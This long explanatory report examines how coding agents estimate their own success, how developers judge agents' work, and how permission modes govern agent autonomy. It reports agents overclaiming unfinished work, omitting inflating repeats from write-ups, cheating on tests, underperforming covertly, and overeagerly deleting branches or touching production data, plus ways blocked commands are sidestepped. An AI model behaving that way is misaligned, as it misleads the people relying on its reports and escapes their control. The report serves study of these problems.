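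| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Broken tasks may explain some of this gap, since OpenAI's audit found that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. But even if the tests had wrongly rejected each model's correct code on 30 broken tasks, the corrected success rates would be 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the estimates made after the work. Broken tasks could therefore explain much of the overconfidence, at least for Opus 4.5, but not all of it.

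Seeing the patch didn't help the models rank tasks. AUROC was 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64 before the work and 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 after it, in the order of the table. With 100 tasks, these differences are well within chance, but one would have expected a clear improvement. One model estimated a 45% chance of successfully adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser because it would need to know an exact name inside the browser's engine. After reading a plausible patch, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

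Opus 4.5's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three quarters, and it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. A developer who stopped runs when the estimate fell would have stopped many that were going to succeed. The Sonnet models' estimates drifted upwards in the earlier experiment, perhaps because there the agent doing the work gave the estimates, whereas here a second copy read the record and looked for signs of confusion. *Last Step Matters* again found overconfidence on long tasks, with an average estimate of 77% at the halfway point and 65% at the end, when agents succeeded 31% of the time.

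Telling the model to look for bugs lowered its estimates of success. For Opus 4.5 and Gemini, it lowered them more on failed patches than on good ones, although the difference could be chance. One fix to a library catalogue added a field to a list. The estimate was 85% in the ordinary review but 25% in the bug-hunting review, which found that a later function would leave the field out of the response anyway. The patch did fail. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered estimates by about 12 points for good and bad patches alike. Anyone could subtract 12 points from the ordinary estimates without paying for a bug-hunting review, which cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23. Rescaling the ordinary estimates worked far better, cutting the average gap between stated and actual success from 42 points to 1. But since those estimates barely ranked the tasks, most of the rescaled ones must lie near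 35%, which is accurate on average but of little use for judging any particular task.

Using another company's model as the reviewer may not solve the problem either. In a small comparison of 25 tasks, both models rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. GPT's patches were better on average, which justifies some of the gap, but all the ratings were too high. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes the newer GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one user's impression, but if it is right, AI reviews of that model's work deserve extra suspicion.

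### Better estimates from past results

The models in these two studies are about a year old or more, but more capable models don't necessarily give better estimates. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a leading commercial model got more questions right than a much smaller one, but its calibration error was nearly twice as large (0.25 against 0.13).

Training can help an agent predict whether it will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent that learned from the outcomes of its own attempts. Training raised the AUROC of its first-step estimates from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Before training, with randomness switched off, the agent had estimated its chance of success at exactly 50% for all 64 tasks.

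*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) gets better results without training by looking up how the model did on earlier tasks. On finished SWE-bench Verified tasks, this method scored between 0.78 and 0.85 with four models, compared with 0.60 to 0.81 for a trained checker that used features of the patch, such as its size. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps and a failed run can show no obvious errors, the method scored 0.86, compared with 0.72 for the models' own stated confidence. The ranking also improved as the store of past results grew.

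A developer can do a crude version of this by logging the kind of task, the agent's estimate and the outcome. Her log will be tiny by comparison, and a new model makes the old entries doubtful, but twenty entries would still show whether a "90%" from this agent is at all informative. She may also do better to ask which parts of the refactoring are most likely to go wrong than to ask for one overall chance of success, because models have shown at least some skill at ranking. However, the studies compared separate tasks, so they don't show that an agent can rank the files within one job.

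### What agents write when they finish

Most developers read the agent's final summary and never ask for its confidence as a percentage. These summaries are slanted in a consistent direction.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts false claims in such summaries by type, and 235 of them, or 69%, overstate what the work achieved. In the largest group, 110 claims, the agent presents unfinished work as complete. In another 71, it says the code handles a condition that it doesn't. In one case, which closely resembles the payments service example, the agent had to give database tables the same indexes whether the software had just created, rebuilt or recovered the tables. Two tests of the indexes passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete", but the code exited before reaching the indexes when a table had certain kinds of key. These figures don't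 measure how often agents make false claims.

An agent's own files sometimes contradict its summary of its work. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, the coding agents claimed to have completed work when their own records indicated otherwise.

Epoch AI found subtler problems on a much larger task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a new way of training AI models. Adjusted for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human invention that neither model had seen, and Fable 5's achieved none. Both write-ups reported better results. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances of a lucky score, and the transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results.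 Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. A reader could check every sentence and still come away with the wrong idea, which makes the slant harder to catch than a false "all tests pass". This was one research task with two models, and research leaves more room for flattering presentation than converting files does. But the models are recent and strong, so better capabilities have not removed the slant.

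Training may cause agents to overclaim. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that if graders can't tell finished work from work that only looks finished, a report that admits to partial coverage may score lower than one that claims full coverage. Training would then discourage agents from admitting what they left undone. The paper doesn't test this explanation, though OpenAI gave a similar one for its model o3's false claims about its own actions.

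OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, from November 2026, reports that a model can perform below its ability without disclosing it, so one failure does not prove that the model can't do the task.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Tests of factual knowledge measure a related habit, guessing when the model doesn't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks each model 3,000 questions without tools and calculates how often it does this, which the firm calls the "hallucination rate", according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

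These differences affect how likely an answer is to be right. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% of the questions correctly. It guesses on about one in nine of the rest, so it gives roughly 5 wrong answers per 100 questions, and 93% of the answers it gives are right. If it had the same knowledge but guessed on half of the rest, it would give 21 wrong answers per 100 questions, and only 73% of its answers would be right.

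The habit also varies between versions. The rate fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, then rose to 59% two months later with GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer who had learned how far to believe one version's confident answers would have had to learn again for the next. A low rate also doesn't mean a model is capable. In September, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that would be far too weak for her refactoring.

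It is unclear how well any of this carries over to coding, where an agent can look up a function instead of guessing its name. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributes guessing partly to tests that don't penalize wrong answers, but adds that attempts which might not work are useful in tasks such as coding new features. Under the break-even formula, the refactoring is worth trying at a 13% chance of success if the checks are good. An agent that refused every job it would probably fail would be less useful to the developer than one that tried and reported the result honestly.

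### Signals worth using

A specific question from the agent can be more useful than the percentage it gives. If Opus 5.5 asks what should happen when a transaction fails halfway, the question points to the gap that ruined the April attempt, and she can fill it in a minute. A lack of questions is much less informative. *Confident and Wrong* (2026), a study of coding agents on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, found that some failures came from misreading the task and that changing the prompt couldn't fix them. An agent that has misread a task has no reason to ask about it, and it may ask several questions about file names but none about refunds.

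The results of tests the agent has run are better evidence than its description of them, provided she looks at the commands and their output. But the agent with the missing indexes also had passing tests, and another said a program would start normally even though its test had never used the real services. Agents can also cheat on tests, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Before the agent converts any code in the refactoring, she can have it write tests for failed transactions and check that they pass on the old code. If it writes them afterwards, they may only confirm whatever the new code does.

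The length of a run is a weaker signal. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports that long runs are more likely to fail, so an agent that has taken three times the usual number of steps is worth checking. But *Confidence Comes from Experience* deliberately ignores step counts, arguing that they predict failure for spurious reasons. A run may be long only because the task is big, or short because the agent skipped half the work.

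She could also run the agent twice from the same starting point and compare the results. If they behave differently, at least one is wrong, and she can look for the error where they differ. Agreement is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose, as with METR's GPT-5 agent, that a third of tasks always succeed, a third always fail and the rest go either way. Suppose also that all failed runs fail in the same way. Two runs will then disagree on one task in six. When they agree, they are both right half the time, which is no better than a single run. In practice, failures vary, so agreement should be some evidence of success. Agreement between different models can also mislead. Before starting work, Kaddour and colleagues' three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. A second run of Opus 4.7 in April might well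 have repeated the first run's misunderstanding in the same six places.

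## How well developers judge the results, and which skills help

Developers have to judge the finished work themselves, because an agent's report, and even a second run, can repeat the mistake they most need to find. They also use these judgments to estimate how likely the agent is to succeed next time, so if they misjudge the work, their estimate will be wrong too.

Suppose the agent succeeds with probability p and she catches a share d of its failures. She counts the failures she misses as successes, so the success rate she sees is

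p + (1 − p)(1 − d)

If the agent succeeds 60% of the time, a developer who catches 90% of its failures sees a success rate of 64%, while one who catches half of them sees 80%. More attempts only make the second developer more confident in the 80% figure, unless the missed failures surface later and she traces them to the agent.

Careless checking also raises the success rate a developer needs for delegation to save time. For the two-hour task on which a missed failure adds 600 minutes, the break-even rate is 0.46 for the first developer and 0.75 for the second. Both delegate because each sees a success rate above her own break-even rate, and the second has the higher opinion of the agent. Compared with 120 minutes by hand, the first developer averages 97 minutes per task with the agent and the second averages 174.

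### The 2025 trial

Developers have misjudged even how long their work takes, which should be the easiest result to judge because it can be timed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR in early 2025 with 16 developers from major open-source projects. The developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting big projects into pieces of an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed AI on some tasks and forbade it on others.

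The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. After the trial, they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), 34 economists predicted a saving of 39%, and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

Developers may not have learned from experience to correct the error because they do each task only once. They know how long a task took with AI but have to guess how long it would have taken without it.

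People can also underestimate the benefit. In an older trial that the same paper describes, developers hired through the freelancing site Upwork finished a standard task 56% faster with GitHub Copilot, but estimated their gain at about 35%. The measured effects in the two trials differed by 75 percentage points, while the developers' estimates differed by only 15. Developers may tend to report a moderate time saving regardless of the measured effect, though this is only a hint because the people, tools and tasks all differed between the trials.

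The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, so the payments developer can't use it to judge Opus 5.5. The gap of about 40 points between the speedup developers believed they got and the measured result could well have persisted with newer tools, because it comes from how people judge their own speed.

### Why METR could not simply repeat it

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 to find out what newer tools had changed. Six months later, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data gave an unreliable signal. By then METR (2026) had results from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories.

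| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 newcomers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. The bigger problem was that the study was losing the developers most enthusiastic about AI and the tasks it suited best. More developers refused to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI.

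Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI makes no difference to eight of them and cuts the other two to one hour each, so it reduces the total from 100 hours to 82. If she keeps those two tasks out of the experiment, it will measure no saving.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speedup, and that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. It bases this on conversations with participants, though the earlier trial showed that such impressions can be far wrong. METR also warns that the very high speedups some participants report may be unreliable. Without a trustworthy measurement, nobody can tell whether developers still misjudge their savings by 40 points or have become more accurate.

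Data from the second trial weakly suggest that developers know where AI helps. The pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found an overall speedup of 6%. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. In Lee and See's terms, the forecasts had some resolution even if their calibration was poor. But TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it made the difference larger, and didn't calculate how much of it could be due to chance.

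### Measurements since then

METR's newest attempt avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which participants had eight hours of active time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Because nobody worked without AI, the pilot can't show how much either model helps, and it covers only one task. But it does measure how much better the new model is than the old one, which is roughly what a developer wants to know after an upgrade, and few other experiments measure this with people doing the work.

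People still report much larger gains in surveys. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their gains between February and April. The median answers were a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value, depending on the question's wording. The two can differ because AI makes some work so quick that people do more of it. An interactive dashboard that AI builds in an afternoon may save days of labour but add hardly anything to the project. METR's own staff, who probably know the 2025 trial better than anyone, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

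Asking a language model instead of the developer doesn't solve the problem. Epoch AI had models estimate how long the merged work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex would have taken by hand. In the second quarter of 2026, the models estimated more than 24 hours of work for 8% of contributor-days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or something else.

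Some of the time a developer saves with AI tools is offset by extra work for colleagues. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more changes needed revision. A developer who measures only the time she spends on her own part of the job will overestimate her team's gain.

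### How a description changes the verdict

Developers usually read about a new model before they try it, and what they read may affect how they judge it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six GPT or Claude models. An introductory page described the model either truthfully or as a stronger or weaker member of its family, so someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. Participants then used the model to recreate an image, write a message about a job application, and invent funny acronyms.

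Before they started, people who had read a flattering description of the model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who had read an unflattering one rated it at 4.79. After three tasks, the two groups' ratings had moved towards each other but still differed. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people had actually used, not on the description. That quality did not predict how people's opinion of the model changed. Their opinion rose when the model met their expectations and when they became more confident at the task.

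The description also changed how people worked, at least on the acronyms. People who thought they had a top model sent more and shorter messages in quick succession, and their final answers were about twice as close to the model's wording. Those who expected less of the model wrote longer messages and treated it more like a partner.

Developers have an advantage over these participants because they can test code, while the participants had no test for whether an acronym was funny. The session was also short and the models are old. But developers also judge many things about code that no test covers, such as whether a design is sensible. The payments developer's memory of April can bias her against Opus 5.5 as an unflattering description would, and a launch announcement can bias her in its favor. She could guard against both by deciding what would count as a good result before the agent starts,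 or by asking a colleague to remove the model's name from two patches before she compares them.

### Confidence in insecure code

Security faults are especially hard to notice because insecure code usually runs. For *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry and colleagues gave 47 students and professionals security-related programming tasks. Those who had help from OpenAI's original Codex model, a predecessor of today's tools, wrote less secure code than those who worked alone and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

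A newer study only partly repeats that result. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers do one Java task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. The developers all knew the researchers would assess security, but none wrote a fully secure program in either condition. When asked whether they had solved the task securely, they said no for eight of the 44 tasks done without Copilot and three of the 44 done with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the overconfidence therefore existed without AI, and it remains unclear whether Copilot added to it.

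Copilot did help people get the code working. On the harder task, connecting a program to a user's Gmail account, 91% succeeded with Copilot and 45% without it, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23. This success may be part of the danger, because a program feels finished once it runs.

Neither experiment used agents. The closest evidence on agents comes from 14 developers Bappy and colleagues watched at work. Only two developers caught a security flaw that the task description hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the agent's new profile page took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could have edited anyone else's profile. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and learned of a kind of attack he admitted he hadn't thought of. Years of experience didn't predict who would catch something. The study can't show whether the agent made people less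 careful, because no group worked without AI.

### What experts do differently

Knowing the subject seems to help more than knowing how to code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. An accountant who has never used Python can rate as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce and catches the case it gets wrong.

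Novices reached "verified success" in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success means that the session achieved what the user wanted and left hard evidence of it, such as passing tests or committed code. Novices achieved at least partial success in 77% of sessions, compared with 91–92% for users rated intermediate or higher. On both measures, most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a developer doesn't need to master a subject to direct an agent well in it.

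The differences were also large when something went wrong, such as a failed test or repeated attempts at the same thing. In those sessions, 4% of novices and 15% of experts still reached verified success. Novices abandoned 19% of them, meaning the session failed and produced no code, while everyone else abandoned 5–7%. That comparison may understate the value of expertise, because experts' troubled sessions tended to involve more valuable and probably harder work.

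Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so the two grades may not be independent. When a session goes badly, users paste in errors, repeat themselves and accept corrections, so the grader may rate them as novices because the session failed. One of its three signals of expertise, who corrects whom, depends on how well Claude is doing in the session. Another overlaps with the definition of success, since a user who asks for tests also produces the passing tests that count as hard evidence of success.

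Anthropic partly addresses this by comparing sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, from users in the same broad occupational group, and by checking some of the model's labels against automatic logs. The same pattern appears for partial success, which doesn't require a test or a commit, so the overlap over tests can't fully explain it. But these checks don't make the two grades independent. It would be more convincing to rate expertise from the user's first message alone and to measure success by whether the code was still in use a month later.

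Transcripts can also end before a fault is discovered. The April refactoring passed every test, so if the developer had committed it, the session would probably have counted as a verified success, even though she threw the work away two days later. If an expert had found the fault during the session, the transcript would have contained evidence of failure instead. Expertise quite plausibly helps, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

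Working in software made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. For partial success, the gap was one percentage point. The payments developer's most useful knowledge may therefore be what should happen when a payment fails halfway, which she didn't tell the agent in April.

### Five skills to practise

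"Expertise" is hard to practise, but parts of it are more manageable. The evidence for these parts varies a great deal.

| Skill | In the refactoring | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Stating what counts as done | Write down what must happen when a transaction fails | Usage data and a small prompting test |
| Splitting work into checkable pieces | Convert ten files, test them, then continue | Practitioners' accounts |
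| Predicting the outcome before looking | Write "70% likely to be right" before opening the changes | Reasoning from known misjudgements |
| Spotting plausible errors | Read the code for failed payments first | Experiments that show how often people miss them |
| Recording failures | Note the model, the cause and the check that caught it | Reasoning only |

Mousavi and colleagues tested a simple version of the first skill by taking 38 of their participants' saved chats and asking Copilot to review the code and improve it according to security best practices. Copilot fixed 13 of the 14 cases in which the code allowed an outdated encryption standard, but only 42% of the cases in which the code failed to check that it was connected to the right server. It neither fixed nor mentioned several flaws in how the Gmail programs handled authorisation. A general request is worth the few seconds it takes,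 but a developer who needs a particular protection should ask for it specifically.

Bappy and colleagues' participants mostly trusted AI with narrow, well-defined tasks. Splitting the work into batches probably helps mainly by limiting how far faults spread, as with the small steps that Huang and colleagues observed. With half an hour of briefing and checking per batch, twenty batches of ten files would take ten hours, which fits within the two days she allowed. But a random batch of ten would have only a 27% chance of including any of the six files that broke in April, so she should put files that handle failed transactions in the first batch.

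A developer has to make her prediction before she sees the result, because afterwards it is easy to believe she expected it. She can measure her accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated chance and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), averaged over tasks. Lower is better. If she says 90% for each of ten tasks and six succeed, she scores 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by saying 50% every time. If she had said 60%, she would have scored 0.24.

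Predictions of how long work will take are harder for a developer to learn from, because she never sees how long the other method would have taken. For tasks she is willing to do either way, she could toss a coin to decide whether to use the agent, as METR did, and compare the average times. She would detect only large effects, since even METR's interval for its 47 newcomers was 24 percentage points wide.

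Of these skills, spotting plausible errors has the most evidence of a problem and the least evidence about how to fix it. The developer who caught the profile flaw had in effect asked where the user's identity came from. A short list of specific questions like this for each kind of code may work better than rereading everything with equal care. To find out how good she is at spotting errors, the developer could ask a colleague to plant ten faults in an agent's patch and see how many she finds, which would give her a rough value for d.

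A developer can also estimate d, the share of faults she catches in review, from a log of failures. If she has caught nine in review and two more have surfaced in production, d is at most 9/11, or 82%, because other faults may still be hidden. Faults that surface late are the easiest to leave out of the log, since by then she has moved on and may be using another model.

### Whether delegating wears down the ability to check

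All of this requires understanding the code, which developers have traditionally gained by writing it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what happens when AI writes some of the code. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had access to a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could produce complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without using AI.

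The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives it as 17%. A summary by Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, puts the averages at 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The score gap was largest on debugging, the skill that matters most for checking an agent's work. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own.

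Results also varied with how people used the assistant.

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or verify repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
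| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The table is a weak basis for advice because the groups are tiny and people sorted themselves into them. Someone who asks about concepts may be more curious, and might have learned more anyway. The group that kept asking the AI to find and fix errors scored lowest, which fits the explanation about debugging, but it had only four people.

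The experiment measured learning something new over about an hour, so it can't show whether experienced developers lose skills they already have. Shen and Tamkin tested only a chat assistant, but they expect agents to harm learning more because agents require even less thought from the user.

Other research points in a similar direction, with some important exceptions. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once that help was no longer available. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the competitive programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users who showed signs of AI-like practice improved more slowly, but those on the rosters of elite programming contests did not. Perhaps the strongest programmers use AI to practise more, while others use it to practise less. *Toward Measuring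 AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) warns against concluding that AI is eroding learning at large. Experiments measure learning in small groups over short periods, while usage records cover many people but don't show what they have learned.

The payments developer's situation is similar to the one in the Trio experiment, because the refactoring moves her service to a library that is new to the codebase. If the agent converts all 200 files, she may never learn how the library handles a failed transaction, and she will have to check the code that does this. Suppose this lowers the share of failures she catches from 90% to 80%. If each failure she misses takes sixty working days to fix, the break-even rate for the refactoring rises from 33% to 46%. To learn how the library works, she could convert the first five files by hand in about three hours, including one that has to undo a failed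 payment.

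## Approving actions and granting autonomy

Before Opus 5.5 converts the remaining files, the payments developer has to decide how much autonomy to give it, meaning how much it may do before she checks or approves. If it asks about every command, she will spend the day answering approval requests. Letting it run without asking could get the job done overnight, but it could also damage something unrelated to the 200 files.

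### Trusting the code and trusting the steps

Suppose the agent converts every file correctly, but tests its work by running a script against the live payments database and overwrites customer records. She would find nothing wrong when reviewing the code, because the damage is in the database. In April she had the opposite problem. The agent only made harmless edits to project files, but the code was wrong. So she has to judge both whether the finished change will work and whether the agent will do harm while producing it.

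Action approval is a developer's permission for one step an agent wants to take. To give it, she has to predict what a command will do before it runs, usually while she is busy with something else, whereas she can read changed code at leisure after the agent has finished.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from inside the company. Agents deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to restructure a production database. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager, because the agents were trying to help but went further than the user intended.

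*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Among the cases of actual harm or a working attack, 42% affected something outside the project, so reviewing the project's code would not reveal the damage. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. Public reports can't show how common such accidents are, since few people write about sessions in which nothing went wrong.

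### From manual approval to full bypass

The harness controls which steps need permission. Anthropic offers five main modes in Claude Code:

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files. It asks before most edits, commands and network access. |
| Accept edits | Also create, change, move and delete files in the project. |
| Plan | Explore and write a plan. Edits normally stay blocked until the user approves it. |
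| Auto | Anything that an automated check doesn't block. |
| Bypass | Almost anything. |

Developers can add allow-rules, which let matching commands run without asking for approval, and deny-rules, which block them even in bypass mode. Anthropic points out that Claude Code itself enforces these rules, whereas instructions in a prompt or project file only influence what the model tries to do. If the payments developer writes "never touch the live database" in the project file, she is relying on the model to obey. Keeping the database password away from the agent protects her even if the model ignores that instruction.

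Rules about commands are easy to get wrong, because different commands can have the same effect. Zhong and colleagues note that when a rule blocks the usual delete command, an agent can delete the same file with Python. For the same reason, a rule that allows all Python programs saves a lot of clicking but permits almost anything.

A sandbox limits which files and network connections a command can reach, however the agent writes the command. This protection is firmer, but it can interfere with legitimate work. Some of the 290 reports describe test suites and builds that wouldn't run inside a sandbox, and repeated prompts to rerun commands outside it push users to turn it off. The agent can still ruin anything inside the sandbox, too.

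Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026, the blogger Willison reported in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It replaces most prompts with a check by a second AI model, called the classifier. Reading and searching need no check, and neither do edits inside the project, because the user can review them through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. In the original design, it first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, and reasons at more length only about actions it would otherwise block. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

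Current versions of Claude Code start most interactive sessions in auto mode. Anthropic warns that this mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. Auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, though the agent still asks them when the prompt explicitly relies on it doing so. For the refactoring, the developer should therefore tell Opus 5.5 to ask about anything her instructions leave open, such as failed transactions.

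### More autonomy with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more. People with about ten sessions stopped the agent in 5% of its turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

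Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, because someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one and so has little need to interrupt. But Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

The rise in automatic approval may also partly reflect who keeps using the tool. The analysis covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. If 200 of 1,000 new users always use automatic approval and the rest never do, the rate starts at 20%. If 150 of the first group and 225 of the second reach 750 sessions, the rate rises to 40% without anyone changing their habits. Following only the heavy users from their first session would show how much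 of the rise came from people changing their habits.

The default setting also affects how much autonomy developers appear to grant. Everyone started with manual approval, so some of the rise may come from people who wanted automatic approval all along but took time to find it. Now that auto mode is the default, the same measurement would show far more autonomy from the first day, even if developers trusted the agent no more than before.

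### Whether models could handle more

Anthropic also found that the longest turns became longer between late September and early January. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic inferred that better models were not the only cause and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang".

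A smooth rise has other possible explanations. Developers may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would spread the effect of a release over time. The product was also improving daily, and its users were changing. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, and Anthropic suggests this happened because the number of users had doubled and people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more limited tasks at work. Changes in users and projects could also have contributed to the earlier rise.

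Anthropic also compares its figures with METR's estimate that Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but warns that the two measures aren't directly comparable. The difference is smaller than it looks, because if an agent needs 20 minutes for a two-hour task, as in the earlier example, it would need about 50 minutes for a five-hour one, barely longer than the longest turns people already allowed. The agent would also fail half of those five-hour tasks.

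Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Both changes could also occur without an overhang, if the models improved and the staff's trust kept pace.

Anthropic may still be right. Gans's model shows how developers can miss improvements in work they never delegate, and many people probably approve steps that need no approval. But usage records show only how much autonomy people gave, not whether more would have been safe. To find out, Anthropic could run a random selection of sessions with fewer approval prompts, then compare the quality of the work and the number of accidents with those in other sessions.

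### What 203 developers reported

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents in August and September 2026. The most common reasons for doing a task without an agent were that it would be faster or easier (59%), that the developer wanted to understand the problem or practise a skill (51%), and that guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than doing the work (38%). The first and third are break-even judgements, while the second is about learning, which the formula leaves out.

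The developers rated how independently they let agents work in each of 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. For testing, 53% gave a 4 or 5, compared with 34% for planning. But differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, while differences between activities accounted for only 2.1%.

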